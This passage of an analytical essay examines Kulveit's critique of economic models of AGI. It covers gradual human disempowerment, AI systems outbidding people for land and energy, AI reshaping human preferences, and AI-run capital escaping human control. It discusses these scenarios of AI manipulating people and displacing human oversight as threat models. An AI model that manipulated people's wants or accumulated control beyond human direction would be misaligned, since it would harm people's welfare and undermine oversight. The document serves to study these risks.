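Kulveit and his co-authors describe two ways this could end. In "relative disempowerment", people remain rich but control less and less of the economy, until nearly all activity serves AI operations. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, as in Korinek's model, or businesses might find AI customers more profitable and stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. Entertainment could become very cheap while necessities became unaffordable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020)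 had warned that humanity would lose its "trade leverage" once machines could sustain and expand an economy without people.

The two statistics don't show that people need to work to keep the economy serving them. If people owned all the capital and spent the returns, they could still do 70 percent of the spending after wages had disappeared. The argument therefore holds only if people also lose the capital or let AI systems decide how to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to expect both, including that firms that insist on human oversight may be too slow to survive competition.

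The worry about supply chains is weaker than the worry about land and energy. A water company that costs 50 a year to run will normally keep serving people who pay it 60 a year, however rich its other customers are. It will stop if AI systems bid up the price of its energy until its costs exceed 60, but that is an instance of the worry about land and energy.

### Wants that AI can change

Economists usually take people's wants as given and ask how well the economy satisfies them. Kulveit compares people living alongside much more capable AI to a five-year-old living with parents. The parents can usually change what the child wants, sometimes through pressure or tricks, but often just by pointing out consequences or introducing the child to something new. The child also understands the world less well, so adults could easily take advantage of the child.

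Suppose someone spends $100 a month on either dinners with friends or an AI companion. At first, each dollar brings them 3 units of satisfaction if spent on dinners and 1 if spent on the companion. After a free trial of the companion, dinners bring 1 unit per dollar and the companion brings 4.

| | Judged by the original tastes | Judged by the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| $100 spent on dinners | 300 | 100 |
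| $100 spent on the companion | 100 | 400 |

The person switches from dinners to the companion and gets what they want both times. Their welfare falls from 300 to 100 when measured by their original tastes, but rises from 100 to 400 when measured by their new ones. They spend $100 either way, so the switch doesn't show up in total spending.

Perrier answers that satisfying a want someone else induced is not as good as satisfying one people formed for themselves. This distinction works for obvious manipulation, but *Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that most wants come from culture. A friend who teaches someone to love opera has also changed that person's tastes. To tell this from manipulation, an economist would have to know how the change came about, which purchases alone don't reveal.

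This problem can arise even if people own all the capital, receive all the income and choose everything they buy. The human share would be 100 percent, and the consumer premise would seem to hold because output would still match what people want.

Changes in preferences could also reduce what people own. Kulveit warns that human preferences might become less self-interested. Suppose people gave AI systems 2 percent of their wealth every year because they had come to believe the systems deserved it. If everyone's capital otherwise grew at the same rate, people would go from owning everything to owning half in about 34 years, without any theft or difference in saving.

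*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the damage from harmful ideas used to be naturally limited, because the ideas needed people to spread them. A community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology often disappeared with it. If AI systems can keep an idea alive by themselves, it could do much more damage to people before it died out.

Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect adult minds from some kinds of interference, as it now protects children. He thinks economists could then no longer start from classical liberal assumptions. One reader replied that many societies already restrict addictive products and are still liberal on the whole. That is true, but a law that separates manipulation from good advice is harder to write than one about cigarettes.

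### Capital that works like labour

Kulveit also questions the division between capital, which people own and accumulate, and labour, which people do. A tractor makes a farmer more productive, but it makes few decisions and cannot learn a new job. An AI system might be as easy to copy as software, learn as a worker does, and even own itself. The division has been unclear before, and he asks whether slaves in a slave economy count as labour or capital.

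The answer can greatly change the labour share. Suppose output is 1,000, of which people's work earns 10, AI systems' work earns 600, and land and other machines earn 390. If companies own the AI systems, the labour share is 1 percent. If the systems own themselves and statisticians treat their pay as wages, it is 61 percent, about the same as in the United States today, even though people's work still earns only 10.

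But the blurred line affects the models less. Restrepo adds human and machine work together, and Korinek uses one equation for the numbers of both people and machines. One economist who replied to Kulveit's essay prefers to divide inputs into hardware, which includes human muscle and machines, and software, which includes human thinking and computer programs.

The same economist largely agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests why economists might keep assumptions they privately doubt.

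### Ten assumptions at 60 percent each

To show how much hidden assumptions matter, Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten of them, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent.

This calculation requires the assumptions to be independent, and those in economic models of AGI probably aren't. For example, if courts still enforce property rights, governments can probably still collect taxes. Suppose society is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and each assumption is 90 percent likely to hold if it does so well and 30 percent likely if it does so badly. Each assumption then still has a 60 percent chance of holding overall.

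| How the assumptions are related | Chance that all ten hold | Chance that both hold, if there are only two |
|---|---|---|
| They conflict as much as possible | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 0.6% | 36% |
| Partly dependent, as in the example | 17% | 45% |
| They all stand or fall together | 60% | 60% |

With ten assumptions, the answer depends heavily on how they are related. Kulveit is aware of this, but he worries more about assumptions that conflict. For example, some economists assume both that people keep a comparative advantage and that anyone can copy an AI system cheaply, which makes the advantage worth very little.

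The calculation also treats a conclusion as worthless if any assumption fails. Kulveit defines a crucial consideration as one that *can* reverse the result, so a conclusion may hold even when an assumption is false. If each false assumption had a 20 percent chance of overturning the conclusion, the conclusion would survive all ten about 43 percent of the time, even if the assumptions were independent.

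Kulveit meant the 0.6 percent as an illustration. In the discussion that followed, he put the chance that the central assumptions hold at roughly 1 in 100 for Trammell and Patel's essay and 1 in 1,000 for a paper by Daron Acemoglu. He did not explain how he reached either number.

### Would one sentence be enough?

Kulveit endorsed several points from an AI-written critique of Trammell and Patel's essay. These points overlapped with Mowshowitz's list of premises. One reader thought they came down to two risks, that AI might be misaligned (pursue goals people don't want) and that institutions such as law and markets might break down. In that case, Trammell could say in one sentence that he assumes neither will happen, instead of listing ten assumptions.

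Kulveit replied that "aligned" is too vague for an essay about who gets what. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI systems in charge of it and tells them to reinvest everything they earn. They do exactly as told, but no person receives the income or can redirect it, even if the philanthropist has second thoughts. If the foundation's capital kept growing faster than everyone else's, the foundation would eventually own nearly everything. According to Kulveit, Trammell would count its wealth as belonging to the human side.

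If "aligned" instead means that AI systems as a whole work for the good of humanity, the foundation is no longer a problem, but the extreme inequality that Trammell and Patel want to address with taxes probably isn't one either.

Kulveit also recommends Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which explains why people couldn't simply buy a share of everything. For example, someone who invests in start-ups through a pension fund pays a series of middlemen and has no say in what the companies do. None of this requires misaligned AI or a breakdown of the law.

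So the reader's sentence would leave out something important, but adding a second sentence would fix most of the problem. Trammell and Patel could have written that they assume people own the capital, receive its income and can decide how to use it. This would be worth adding because it makes clear that a prediction about the heirs of today's investors depends on all three assumptions.

### The case for narrow models

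The same reader wanted an example of a model whose conclusions fail once AI systems consume or influence what people want. Models that predict explosive growth or a falling labour share don't seem to be affected. In Restrepo's model, for example, the labour share approaches zero whether people or AI systems consume the output. This is a good objection to the broader claim that most economic models of AGI are irrelevant or misleading. The premises about people matter when an economist uses output and wages to draw conclusions about welfare.

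Kulveit accepts that economists can use a model to isolate one mechanism if they state clearly where it applies, but he objects when they present such a model as a forecast. He says the paper includes the conditions, while summaries and social media posts spread the conclusion without them. For example, Lichtenberg's article on Restrepo told readers that AI could not make people collectively poorer. Restrepo himself also wrote that AGI "cannot make us collectively worse off".

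Narrow models also make hidden assumptions easier to find. Thompson and colleagues praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which they say makes a rigorous discussion possible. Critics could then show how scarce land pushes wages below his floor, and by how much. *Gradual Disempowerment* covers far more of what might go wrong but has no comparable equations, so it is harder to tell how much human ownership would prevent the outcomes it describes.

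Economists can drop the usual premises without giving up their methods. Kulveit names Korinek as the main example of someone who avoids the mistakes he describes, and Korinek's model of competition for land uses ordinary production functions. Hadfield and Koh use standard market theory to ask what happens to prices when AI agents shop for people. Another reader of Kulveit's essay suggested looking next at market power, since most models assume close competition but a few chip makers might capture much of the gain from AI.

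### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Kulveit's other main example, Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), is a much less obvious target. Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of work it will affect by the average saving on that work. With roughly 5 percent of work affected and a saving of about 14 percent, productivity rises by only about 0.7 percent in total.

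This estimate hardly depends on the premises about people. It assumes that people will keep working and buying things for a decade, but the multiplication is the same whoever owns the machines. Acemoglu also predicts a wider gap between capital and labour income. This gap means inequality among people only if people own the capital, which is a safe assumption over ten years if AI stays as limited as he expects.

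Acemoglu's doubtful premise is about what AI will be able to do. In Korinek, Jones and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If AI affected 40 percent of all work and saved 30 percent on it, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 12 percent, although the method is reliable only for small changes. Kulveit's odds of 1 in 1,000 make most sense as a judgement that AI will do far more than Acemoglu assumes. That may well be right, but it is a disagreement about AI's capabilities, and Acemoglu states his figures for those openly.

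Acemoglu even lets output and welfare move in opposite directions. He considers new products that manipulate people and calculates that they might add 2 percent to GDP while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. He gets the welfare figure by multiplying 2 percent by 19/53, a ratio taken from a study of American students' use of TikTok and Instagram. Each student used the platform partly because the others did, so on average they wanted about $53 to give it up alone for four weeks but would have paid about $19 to have everyone, themselves included, give it up.

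Critics called this part of the paper too pessimistic. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu has no evidence that AI will do the same kind of harm as social media, or that harmful new products will outweigh good ones. Tyler Cowen, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), doubts that people feel trapped into using AI image generators because their friends do. He thinks people simply find them fun.

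These are fair objections to the 0.72 percent figure, but economists could ask people who use AI companions the same two questions. The answers would be less useful if the companions had already changed what those people wanted.
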